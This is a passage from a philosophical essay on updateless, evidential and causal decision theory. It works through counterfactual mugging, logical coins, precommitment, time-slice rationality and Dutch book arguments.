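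The agent updates and gives the statement a probability of 0.99. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies have seen "true", and together they win $0.99N. If it is false, only 0.01N copies have seen "true", and they lose $10N. The agent calculates

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ 0.88N

and accepts. It would accept even if it stood to lose $9,800 for every dollar it could win, which amounts to betting as though the statement were 99.99 per cent likely to be true.

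It should refuse. Under the original probabilities, the policy of accepting is worth ½ × 0.99N − ½ × 10N, an average loss of about $4.50 per copy. The calculation that favours accepting counts the calculator's answer twice, once as a probability and again as the number of copies who saw it. Counting it once gives the right odds of 99 to 1, and an agent can do this in two ways. A selfish agent can update and consider only its own money, which makes the bet worth 0.99 − 10 = −$9.01. An impartial agent can leave its probabilities at 50 per cent and account for the answer through the number of copies, as UDT does.

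Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't update before it calculates expected utility. The agent still responds to evidence, but updating describes what happens within the calculation. One reader thought the double count was legitimate, because the number of copies that bet along with the agent is a real effect of its decision. That is a good reason to count the copies, but not to update as well, and agents who do both end up poorer on average. Another reader suggested that identical copies of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, rewarded for their joint winnings, could learn this mistake. If someone offers bets only to the copies who saw one particular answer, more copies learn from a win than from a loss.

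This argument for being updateless requires no concern for counterfactual selves. The agent wants only to add up correctly what happens to real copies, and it makes the same choice as a selfish person who updates in the ordinary way.

### Helping a copy without helping a counterfactual self

One can also accept the argument without being committed to paying Omega. A reader of Christiano's argument considered an agent that, like Fallenstein's naive updater, drops only the worlds where nobody makes its observation. In the calculator case, some copies see "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the agent drops no worlds and bets correctly. In a small world with a single coin toss, it still drops the heads branch and keeps its $100.

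Such an agent would help a real copy whose experience has just diverged from its own, but not a self who never existed. The same reader thought it reasonable to help both, and possible for a selfish agent to help neither. But the reader suspected that helping only the real copy relied on a confusion about what it means to exist. Helping only the nonexistent self might rely on a confusion about personal identity. The psychologically selfish Beauty comes close to doing this, since she values the woman who might have existed instead of her but not the one who exists beside her.

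The first combination is much easier to defend, because a copy who is given two units exists and will enjoy them. After tails, nobody enjoys Omega's $10,000, unless the heads branch is real in some sense that the agent has overlooked.

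## Whether the other self exists: quantum, ordinary and mathematical coins

The kind of coin Omega uses can determine whether anyone receives its $10,000. Suppose Omega measures a particle that is equally likely to give "heads" or "tails". On the many-worlds view, both results occur, each in a branch with half the total weight, and each branch contains a version of the agent. The version who sees tails loses $100 by paying, but the version who sees heads also exists and receives $10,000. Weighting these amounts by branch gives the usual average gain of $4,950 from paying.

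An agent that cares equally about both selves should therefore pay, if it treats its choice as evidence of Omega's prediction in the other branch. A CDT agent still refuses, as does an agent that cares only about the person in its own branch. Paying requires only the kind of altruism that would lead someone to give two units of pleasure to a copy.

Adding up dollars across branches is a value judgement. Some defenders of the many-worlds view think the probability of a quantum result is how much a rational agent cares about the branch where it occurs. But if both selves are real, someone might also care how evenly they share the money, and want a larger reward before letting one pay for the other.

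In Nesov's original case the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, which removes this reason for paying. With a total branch weight of h for heads, paying benefits real people on balance only if 10,000h is more than 100(1 − h), which means h must be above about 0.0099. At a weight of one in a thousand, paying costs $99.90 on average and brings in $10. A coin can be fair in the everyday sense and still land tails in almost every branch, because calling it fair may express only our ignorance of the throw. *Probabilities are not the right concept* makes a similar point about a 10 per cent chance of rain, which someone can estimate without knowing how much quantum effects contribute to it.

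Now suppose Omega tosses an ordinary coin in a small world that contains only one agent, one Omega and one toss. If the coin lands tails, a heads self could have existed but never does. An agent that cares only about real people therefore keeps its $100, however generous it is towards them.

The coin can also be mathematical, as in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on an even digit. Here the rewarded self isn't even possible, because pi has the same digits in every possible world.

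| Coin | The self who would get $10,000 | Choice of an impartial EDT agent that cares only about what is real |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum measurement, many-worlds view | Real, in another branch | Pays |
| Ordinary toss, one small world | Possible but never real | Keeps the $100 |
| Ordinary toss, large random world | Real, somewhere else | Pays |
| Digit of pi | Impossible | Keeps the $100 |

### Other selves in a large world

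The third row of the table reflects what a reader claimed in the discussion of Christiano's calculator case, that in a large and sufficiently random world, an impartial EDT agent acts as though it were updateless, even if it drops every world where nobody makes its observation. In such a world, when Omega's coin lands tails for the agent, another lands heads somewhere else for a copy with the same history up to that moment.

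We can work out how large the world has to be. Suppose it contains N copies of the agent, each with its own perfect Omega and its own fair toss. An agent that sees tails learns that the tosses didn't all land heads, so it drops the one possibility in which they did. Before dropping it, the agent expected N/2 copies to see heads and N/2 to see tails. The dropped possibility had a probability of 1/2ᴺ and contained N copies seeing heads, so it takes N/2ᴺ from the first figure and nothing from the second. If all the copies choose alike, the agent should pay when

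(1 − 2/2ᴺ) × G > C,

where G is again the reward and C the cost. A single agent with a concern weight of 1 − 2/2ᴺ would follow the same rule. With one copy the weight is zero, with two it is 0.5, and with eight it is above 0.99, which is enough to accept even Dai's deal of $101 against $100. Yet this agent has updated and cares about nobody who doesn't exist.

The result depends on the tosses coming out differently for different copies. If they all watch the same coin, or if the laws of nature make every such coin land tails, the extra copies make no difference. The agent must also value money for distant copies as much as money for itself, and treat its choice as evidence of theirs. It must update only by ruling out worlds, which avoids the double counting in the calculator case. A world large enough to contain many Omegas presumably also contains some No-megas, so the agent still has to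 judge which are more common.

The agent doesn't have to be sure that the world is large. Suppose it gives probability L to a world with a thousand copies of itself, and otherwise expects to be alone. If it adds up everyone's dollars, it pays when L is above about one in 100,000, because the large world contains much more money. If it averages over its copies, it pays when L is above one in 100. Many people give a higher probability than that to an enormous universe or to the many-worlds view, so those who are impartial have a reason to pay Omega that doesn't involve merely possible selves.

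### Caring about every mathematical structure

In a comment on the post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai recalls that his first account of UDT took the Level 4 Multiverse, Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all mathematical structures exist, as its default setting. His theory therefore didn't rely on the physical universe being large. He used this setting because we can't rule out that all these structures exist physically, and because we might have preferences about them directly, in which case they needn't exist physically.

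If the hypothesis is true, even the small world has a counterpart in which the coin lands heads, because a world with the same laws and a slightly different throw is also a consistent structure. Dai thinks updatelessness about ordinary facts fits this picture very well. He asks why, if all possible worlds exist, you should give zero weight to the ones you don't observe.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai favours the view that probabilities measure how much one cares about each world. On this view, an agent doesn't need a separate reason to care about its heads self, because the one-half by which it multiplies the $10,000 already measures how much it cares about the worlds where that self lives. When the agent sees tails, it learns which world it is in, but the other worlds are no less real and it has no reason to care less about them, so an agent that updates and keeps the $100 has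 changed its values.

This may also explain why the degree of care matches the coin's chance. Suppose 1,024 worlds agree on everything the agent knew before the toss and differ only in ten small details of the throw. If the coin lands heads in half of them, an agent that cares about all of them equally gives heads a weight of one half, without having any special attitude to coins.

A common alternative to equal care is to give more weight to simpler worlds, meaning those that a shorter computer program could produce. Dai points out that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so this weighting depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the example of a convoluted machine on which "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. Choosing that machine looks like an error if the weights are beliefs, but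 it is an odd taste if they are degrees of care. By the same reasoning, someone who cares less than a hundredth as much about heads worlds as about tails worlds should refuse Omega, and UDT gives no grounds for calling them mistaken.

When a reader raised this kind of worry, Dai asked whether they would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, they already care more about simple worlds. The reader called this a good point, but thought that years of failed wishes were evidence that one simple world is the real one. *What does probability really mean?* (2022) reports that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation, but expresses reservations.

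### When the coin is a digit of pi

The multiverse of mathematical structures contains no self who sees an odd 10,000th digit. Dai acknowledges this limit in his comment, writing that it seems to make no sense to suppose that impossible worlds all exist too.

Nesov devised the case to attack the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth couldn't have been false. He thought it was essentially the same as the original mugging and that a person should most likely pay in both, though he had changed his mind more than once.

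Omega's forecast is harder to define here. Suppose Omega asks about the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and the agent can calculate digits for itself. The agent plans to pay only if the digit is odd. If Omega simulates the agent thinking about this digit, the simulated agent finds that it is odd and pays. Omega then gives $10,000 to an agent that would have kept its money if the digit were even. To prevent this, Nesov has Omega change the agent's program by replacing the result of the calculation with "even", then run the altered program, which does not pay. He regards this as the same operation as changing what an agent remembers about a coin.

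It isn't obvious which part of the program to alter, since the calculation may not appear as a separate step. Nesov answered that the meaning of the problem determines the right part. A reader asked whether he would still pay if Omega replaced "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "0", and how anyone could compute what he would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that a fact like 0 being even would be harder to alter because it affects far more of what an agent knows, but he expected the idea to apply there too.

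The reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit were different. Omega's answer would depend on how someone had programmed Omega, and an agent that knew the program could rewrite itself to collect the reward. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises a similar difficulty. If the digit is odd, it makes no sense to ask what you would have done after checking and finding it even, because checking would have shown you that it was odd.

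Both critics accept a version in which the agent doesn't check. Omega can then run the agent's program with the false report that the digit is even and see what it does.

### How much mathematics to forget

There is a time before a coin toss when nobody knows the result, but the 10,000th digit of pi was never open. An updateless agent therefore has to decide how much mathematics to ignore when it judges its policies. Let p be the probability of an odd digit from the chosen starting point. The policy of paying is worth

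$10,000p − $100(1 − p),

which is positive if p is above about 0.0099. If the agent starts from complete ignorance of the digit, p is 0.5 and it pays. If it starts after a quick calculation that leaves a 2 per cent chance of an odd digit, paying is worth $102 and it still pays. If it starts after a better calculation that leaves a chance of 0.5 per cent, paying is worth −$49.50 and it refuses.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* holds that a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute the digit, should agree to pay. The problem arises when this agent has to write a smarter program that will face Omega on its behalf. Telling the program to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the agent writes a program that pays. The program may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 when it faces Omega, but it still pays. An agent that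 already knew the digit was even would have written a program that refuses.

If the prior measures care, the starting point determines whom the agent cares about. An agent that starts out not knowing the digit gives half its concern to a self that couldn't have existed. Dai's original theory mostly avoids this, because UDT1 and UDT1.1 do update on mathematics. If the agent can work out the digit with its mathematical intuition, it gives the odd case no weight. Dai tried to change this in a version called UDT2, but wasn't satisfied with the result.

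Several people have tried to reduce the digit case to an ordinary coin toss. Nesov suggested treating the position of the digit as random. Omega could have asked about the 10,001st digit instead of the 10,000th, and the agent would then have faced an odd one. If different Omegas in a large world ask about different positions, some real copies do face odd digits, and an impartial EDT agent has a reason to pay for their sake. But this changes the problem, and it doesn't help if every Omega asks about the 10,000th digit.

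Dai suggested that the agent might be uncertain about its own program. When its calculation returns "even", the agent can wonder whether the digit is even or whether the calculation is running inside Omega's altered simulation. It should then act as though it didn't know the answer, and pay. This account requires no impossible worlds, but it makes the case about being simulated, and the agent pays for the sake of a real person outside the simulation.

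In the discussion below *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, the post's author made the related suggestion that, because an agent can't verify a long calculation all at once, it might be a version of itself that wrongly believes the digit is even. A reader replied by quoting a draft report by Martín Soto, which argues that an agent calculating the digit in its head may notice that Omega has lied to it. To prevent this, the report says, Omega would have to falsify the part of the agent's thinking that does the calculation, and there is no principled way to decide which part that is. The post's author replied that some part of the computation must be doing the calculation, but later withdrew some of the wording. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sets aside all questions about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, which makes the theory more manageable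 but leaves this case unaddressed.

### Soto's free parameter

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that no general rule can settle which facts an updateless agent should take as given from the start. Whatever the fact, the agent has something to gain both from letting its choices depend on it and from ignoring it. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi may help the agent in situations it can't yet foresee. But if its choices depend on the digit, it stops cooperating with the self it would have been if the digit had been different. The same trade-off applies to the hundredth digit, the tenth digit and the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem.

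Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision will itself depend on what the agent has learned. The exception is an agent that ignores the new facts entirely, which is simply updateless. An agent could avoid the problem if it knew exactly when each fact would matter. For instance, if the digit would be useful only in a television quiz, the agent could work it out for the quiz and forget it afterwards. But agents rarely know this in advance. Soto and Demski's framework for agents that learn mathematics over time leaves what to update on as a free parameter.

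Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn a fact and react to it as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his question was how much the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. The answer depends on the agent's prior.

This matters most when such agents meet. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can be aggressive or give way, and both do worst if both are aggressive. A player who learns that the other has committed to aggression does best by giving way. Someone who expects a timid opponent may therefore prefer to commit to aggression before learning anything more, and two players who do this end up in a conflict that neither wanted. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) raises a similar problem for people who want to build their separate goals into one AI. They could fix the weight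 of each goal now, let the AI set the weights when it knows more, or bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

One reader proposed that agents should update on their own computations but not on their observations. Such agents would pay Omega when the bet depends on an ordinary coin, refuse when it depends on a digit of pi, and never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated, and thought other agents might still gain by ignoring some of their calculations. The reader still preferred to lose a little in rare cases like the digit of pi. That seems a reasonable trade-off, though the rule depends on judging which cases are rare, and an agent with a different prior could judge differently.

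### What has to exist

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that disputes about UDT and FDT are largely disputes about what exists. Its example is a blackmail case like Schwarz's. A near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing fact about you unless you pay $100, and it wouldn't have made the threat if it had expected you to refuse. Hardly anyone objects to committing beforehand to refuse, so the dispute is about people who never made that commitment, or an AI that receives the threat just after someone switches it on.

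The post gives three ways to make sense of refusing in that position. There may be other branches of reality in which your refusal prevents the blackmail. Refusing may make your present situation impossible, so that something else happened all along. Or you may be the abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens in the real world. The author is sympathetic to all three, but thinks most people would reject them and that defenders of FDT should say openly which they accept.

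The choice among them affects which coins an agent should pay on. If the coin is quantum, someone in another branch can receive the money, but the 10,000th digit of pi is even in every branch. If anyone can specify how, an abstract computation can still run on the false premise that the digit is odd.

In a footnote, the post considers whether an agent could care about alternative realities without believing in them. It dismisses this as a formal trick and claims that nobody cares about something they don't on some level believe is real. But the second of Dai's two grounds for his multiverse is that we might have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not they exist. Christiano considers such preferences too, although the post cites his doubts about whether our own world is real as support for its view. The footnote's claim may be true of most people, but it rests on intuition,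 and it wouldn't apply to an AI whose designer had written such preferences into its utility function.

Several readers said no special metaphysics is needed. One described an agent that has ordinary beliefs about what exists and calls an action good when it belongs to the best strategy. The author asked in what sense refusing is best for the newly created AI, which will be worse off for it. The reader answered that refusing is best according to the AI's model of what follows from each strategy it might have. That is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the AI should judge by strategies rather than by the consequences of individual acts.

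Another reader pointed out that an agent following CDT also imagines impossible things, since in a deterministic world it compares several actions but could only ever have performed one. The author had already answered this in a footnote to the post, arguing that such an agent can make any of those possibilities real by choosing it, whereas an agent following FDT imagines making its own present situation impossible. The author granted in reply that the difference is one of degree, but thought it a huge one. A third reader thought it was wrong to ask whether a situation exists, because existence comes in degrees. On this view, refusing blackmail makes the branches without blackmail exist more and the blackmailed branches exist less. It doesn't rescue anyone in the other branches, since no one there is being blackmailed. This view is at least as strange as the claims it was meant to replace,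 and it resembles the point about transparent boxes, where leaving the small box makes fortunate selves more likely but no richer.

The most down-to-earth objection came from poker. The best strategy sometimes requires a player to fold at random, even with a hand that would do better on average if they raised. When the dice come up "fold", the player gives up that money, and nobody asks whether the other results of the dice exist. The author answered that poker players can commit to a strategy beforehand and usually play many hands. The reader then imagined a single game against an alien who will never meet another human, and said that game theorists would still advise folding. The author thought any who did would be wrong. The author's alternative, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, asks people to keep only the resolutions they have actually made, so it makes no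 claims about other worlds.

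## Coins tossed before and after a commitment

A commitment can govern only the choices that come after it, so how much of UDT's advice it can reproduce depends on when the agent makes it. Suppose an agent has no concern for selves its observations have excluded, but today it can irrevocably fix all its later choices.

This agent faces three separate counterfactual muggings, each with a cost of $100 and a reward of $10,000. In the seen toss, the agent has seen that the coin landed tails, and Omega will ask for the $100 tomorrow. In the hidden toss, Omega made its forecast and tossed the coin last week, but the agent knows neither result. In the coming toss, Omega will make its forecast and toss the coin next week.

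Before the toss, both results are still possible. An agent that binds itself to pay on tails causes Omega to predict that it will pay, so binding is worth the usual $4,950. CDT and EDT agents therefore both bind themselves to pay.

EDT and CDT agents disagree about the hidden toss. For an EDT agent, binding itself to pay is strong evidence that Omega forecast payment last week, so binding is again worth $4,950. A CDT agent treats the forecast as settled. If q is the probability that Omega forecast payment, binding itself to pay is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 − $50 and binding itself to refuse is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000, so refusing is $50 better whatever q is.

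Both agents give heads a probability of zero on the toss they have already seen, so binding themselves to pay on it would gain them nothing and cost them $100. An agent following UDT pays in all three cases without needing the power to bind itself.

| | Seen toss | Hidden toss | Coming toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| EDT with binding | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| CDT with binding | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

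The time of the toss doesn't matter by itself. The EDT agent's choice depends on whether it has seen the result, and the CDT agent's depends on whether Omega has made its forecast. If Omega tossed the coin last week but won't make its forecast until next week, a CDT agent that hasn't seen the result will bind itself to pay.

As with Stastny's first motivation, ordinary prudence explains these commitments, because either self may turn out to be the real one. Commitment can therefore replace concern for counterfactual selves only while the agent doesn't know which self is counterfactual.

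An agent may also have partial evidence about the result. Suppose a witness to the hidden toss says that it landed tails. If the witness is right 95 per cent of the time, the EDT agent gives heads a probability of 0.05, and binding itself to pay is still worth $500 − $95 = $405. If the witness is right 99.9 per cent of the time, binding is worth $10 − $99.90 = −$89.90, so the agent won't do it. An agent following UDT still gives heads a weight of one half, however reliable the witness is.

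### Agents that would rewrite themselves

A theory is reflectively consistent if its followers would not choose to replace it with another. CDT and EDT are not, because an agent following either would rewrite itself if it expected enough counterfactual muggings. The agent does best to adopt a general rule, such as always following the policy that looks best by the probabilities it holds when it makes the change. That rule is UDT with those probabilities as a permanent prior, and an agent that already follows UDT has no reason to change.

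This is a good argument for agents that can rewrite themselves to stop updating from now on, but it gives them no reason to undo the updates they have already made. The rewritten agent inherits a probability of zero for heads in the toss it has seen, so it will refuse to pay for that toss however long Omega waits. A CDT agent's successor will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the rewriting, because according to CDT the rewriting came too late to affect the forecast.

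An act is not necessarily rational just because it was rational to make oneself perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells a case of Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, then tells the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer work on him, the robber's best option is to leave. Taking the drug was sensible, but what the man says afterwards is not. A critic of UDT can similarly argue that an agent was rational to rewrite itself so that it would pay Omega, but is irrational when it pays.

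Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds that a good theory need not recommend itself to every agent. Someone who knows how a coin landed but expects to forget the result before betting would prefer a rule of always betting on the side that came up. Someone who values happiness now but expects to value only money later would prefer a rule that keeps promoting happiness. Neither preference shows that the theory gives bad advice, so Meacham requires a theory to recommend itself only to agents whose utilities stay the same, who update in the standard way and who expect to follow the theory.

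EDT fails even this restricted test in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But if Christiano is right that looking into the boxes changes what a selfish person wants, the test doesn't apply to that person, because it requires utilities to stay the same. The argument from reflective consistency is therefore strongest against someone who wants the same things before and after looking, such as a person who would give the money to a hospital.

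### Philosophers on keeping to a plan

Long before anyone proposed UDT, philosophers were arguing about whether to carry out plans that are no longer beneficial. A standard example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983). A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink it. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and if you can foresee this, it is hard to form the intention tonight.

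David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think a rational person can win the million. Gauthier had already defended constrained maximisation, the policy of keeping agreements with people disposed to keep theirs, even when breaking one would benefit you. McClennen defends resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even if you would now prefer to do something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves their concerns, even if this sometimes leads to an act that serves them less well than another would. On this view, someone who was right to plan to drink the toxin should drink it. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd.

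The concerns here are the agent's own, and the person who drinks the toxin is the one who has the million. Neither Gauthier nor McClennen asks anyone to care about a counterfactual self. Their reasoning also doesn't obviously extend to paying Omega after tails, because "did well to adopt the plan" can mean two things. Someone who planned to pay did well by the odds before the toss but badly by the result, since the plan has brought them nothing and will now cost them $100. We can't tell from the toxin puzzle which meaning matters, because the plan there was good in both senses.

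Michael Bratman's reasons for keeping to plans also concern people who exist. He thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and that people should consider how they will view their choices when the plan ends. Someone who plans to save for retirement therefore shouldn't keep putting it off, because they will regret the delay later. But someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails will have $100 more and nothing to regret, unless they regret being the kind of person who refuses.

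Meacham's own proposal does not require an earlier plan. He begins with an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 units by being expelled from Eden. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

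Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself, and that the fault doesn't lie with standard decision theory. Meacham disagrees. A case in which she can bind herself is a different case, he argues, and doing well there doesn't excuse a theory for its advice when she can't. He therefore looks for a rule that tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act. Let a comprehensive strategy, CS, give an act for every decision problem the agent might face. Its score is

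CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence in world w given that it follows the strategy, iu(w) is the utility it initially gave to that world, and the sum runs over all worlds. Meacham calls choosing by this score cohesive decision theory. It closely resembles UDT1.1, but has no account of algorithms or logical consequences, so someone who uses it must still choose between an evidential and a causal version. In its evidential version, an agent that began life before the seen toss, with no information about it, pays Omega in all three muggings.

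Whether someone who has always seen a blue sky should pay the blue-sky mugger depends on what counts as an initial credence. If initial credences are the first ones the person ever had, and these already ruled out a green sky, the person should refuse. Meacham finds this reading arbitrary and prefers the credences one ought to have with no evidence at all, which imply that the person should pay. The second reading easily covers people who could never have made a commitment, but it replaces the wishes of a real earlier self with those of someone who has never existed.

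Meacham never appeals to concern for other selves. Asked why people should act on credences they have given up, he answers that his rule is justified so far as its advice is intuitively right. This works well for Eve, who keeps most of the apple and her place in Eden. It works less well for Omega's offer, because people's intuitions about paying are divided. Meacham admits that the rule also has odd results. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if the alcoholic expects to drink.

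He also sketches a global version, which assigns a strategy to every possible agent so that different agents can coordinate. Each agent still scores the strategies by its own utilities. As in UDT, these can include concern for what happens in excluded worlds, but the rule doesn't require an agent to care about anyone else for their own sake.

### Yesterday's self as another person

DiGiovanni rejects the requirement, shared by these theories, that an agent's choices at different times should fit together. The actual world is the only one he cares about for its own sake, and he isn't persuaded that all possible worlds exist. He thinks the usual reason for acting as though one cared about other possible worlds is a duty to be consistent over time, and he finds no independent case for that duty.

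He relies here on the idea of separate selves over time, which Brian Hedden defends in *Time-Slice Rationality*. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman quotes the book's two main claims, that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time, and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, your wish yesterday that you pay Omega has no more authority over you than a stranger's wish.

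Yesterday's self can still bind you, but DiGiovanni doesn't think that merely forming an intention does this. Someone who resolves to go to the gym usually goes because they have come to look forward to being fit or would feel foolish turning back. Someone who promises to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. These feelings change what the later self wants to do. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine working himself up to leave money in a transparent box so that he would feel worse about taking it when he saw it.

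DiGiovanni applies the same idea to a question that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, Carlsmith would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay the driver, since that would give him a reason to pay. He asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, shouldn't burn $5 because the driver demands it after bringing you safely to town. Burning the money wouldn't help you survive, because you're already safe, and the same is true of your later self paying the driver.

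Schwarz defends a similar view of future choices in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, using a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You face Newcomb's problem with nothing in the transparent box, and $100 in the opaque box if the predictor expected you to take only that one. After choosing, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. You win $25 or lose $75 if you bet that it was right, and win $75 or lose $25 if you bet that it was wrong. You trust the predictor, so you will bet that it was right.

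Suppose you are confident that the predictor expected you to take one box. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, you should take one box and then bet that the prediction was right, for a total of $125. Yet taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would have brought $175. Schwarz sees no mistake in this, because at each stage you control only your current choice and should treat your later choice like another person's. Two people who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

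Dai finds DiGiovanni's position puzzling. If you care only about the one real world, your later self wants what you want and knows more about which world that is, so Dai asks why you would ever want to overrule it. DiGiovanni answers that knowing more gives the later self different incentives. In the desert, the hitchhiker is better off if the driver expects them to pay, but once they reach the cash machine, they are better off keeping the money.

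That seems right for the hitchhiker, because binding oneself changes what the driver does. It is less satisfying for the hidden toss, where Omega acted last week and binding can't change what it did. An EDT agent still wants to bind itself, overruling its better-informed later self, because doing so would be good news. A CDT agent has no such wish, so Dai's puzzle is more of a problem for people who, like DiGiovanni, favour EDT.

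Other philosophers deny that rationality concerns only single moments. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that there are norms for reasoning, which governs how attitudes change over time. Podgorski (2016) likewise defends norms for mental processes that take time. Hedden replied that any such norms would derive from requirements on single moments, because reasoning is good if it tends to leave one with better attitudes. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one norm that spans time, a requirement to fill in the details of a plan made only in outline.

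Even if these critics are right, their norms don't require anyone to pay after seeing how the coin landed. An agent that keeps its $100 can reason flawlessly, and it has no plan to fill in if it never made one. The norm about plans might apply to someone who once made a general resolution to act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to acting, and who now has to work out how that resolution applies to Omega's request.

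### Bets that lose however the coin lands

A more direct objection to DiGiovanni is that people who ignore consistency over time can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In Briggs's version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty can bet on the coin on Sunday and again each time she wakes. Suppose the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an average gain of $1.50. Each bet on waking loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

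As a thirder, Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. If she follows EDT, she also expects to make the same choice at the other awakening, so she counts the $6 twice on tails. The bet is then worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, and she accepts. But she loses $2 overall whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12).

In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni replies that it matters whether Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, then given her beliefs on Sunday, she should take the first bet and bind herself to refuse the rest. If she can't, she has to decide when she wakes, and by then she thinks tails is likely enough to make the bet worthwhile. The first bet is over, and whether she took it doesn't affect the second. On his view of persons, the loss results from the choices of two people, neither of whom could control both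 choices.

Critics ask in what sense someone endorses a way of updating if they would commit never to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that EDT compares only the acts available at the time. Someone bound by a commitment has no other act available, while someone who isn't bound uses their updated beliefs. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that Beauty, who foresees the loss on Sunday, has identified something wrong with the person who will wake.

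Dutch book arguments are awkward for either side to use because, as *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* notes, philosophers have also used them to defend the standard rule for updating. If sure losses over time prove nothing, that defence fails too. DiGiovanni can accept this, because his own case for updating doesn't rest on bets.

He also points out that a more cautious kind of updating doesn't prevent every sure loss. Suppose Beauty rules out only the worlds in which nobody makes her observation. In Briggs's case she rules out nothing when she wakes, so the probability of heads stays at one half. The bet is then worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $19 = −$3.50, and she refuses it. But Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the work on CDT and simulated copies, found a different Dutch book that works against this agent.

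In a simplified version of Conitzer's case, one coin determines whether Beauty wakes on Monday in a white room or a black one. If a second coin lands heads, she also wakes on Tuesday in a room of the other colour, with no memory of Monday. If she sees white walls, she rules out the worlds in which she wakes only in a black room, which had a probability of one quarter. The second coin lands heads in two of the remaining three quarters, so she now gives heads a probability of 2/3, the same figure a thirder gets.

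Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $1 if the second coin landed heads and loses $3 if it landed tails. The colour of the walls doesn't affect whether the bet is good, so if she accepts it in a white room, she should expect to accept it in a black one. She therefore wins $2 in total if the coin landed heads. She values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, and accepts.

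She is also offered a Sunday bet that wins $2.60 if the second coin lands tails and loses $2.20 if it lands heads. The bet is worth 20 cents on average, so she takes it. On heads she wins $2 and loses $2.20, and on tails she wins $2.60 and loses $3. She loses money overall either way because she updated as if the two rooms were different situations but counted her winnings as if they were the same one.

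An updateless agent refuses the $1 bet, since accepting it in both rooms is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −50 cents using the original probabilities. Under one proposed repair for EDT, the agent also refuses, because it identifies with everything that is perfectly correlated with it. The woman in the white room then can't rule out worlds with only a black room, because they contain someone who chooses just as she does. Taken literally, this repair would also make her pay Omega. The heads branch contains a perfect forecast of her, which is perfectly correlated with her, so she could no longer rule heads out.

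CDT avoids both Dutch books as described here, because Beauty doesn't count what she wins in another room as an effect of her present choice. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which followers of CDT lose money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book over time.

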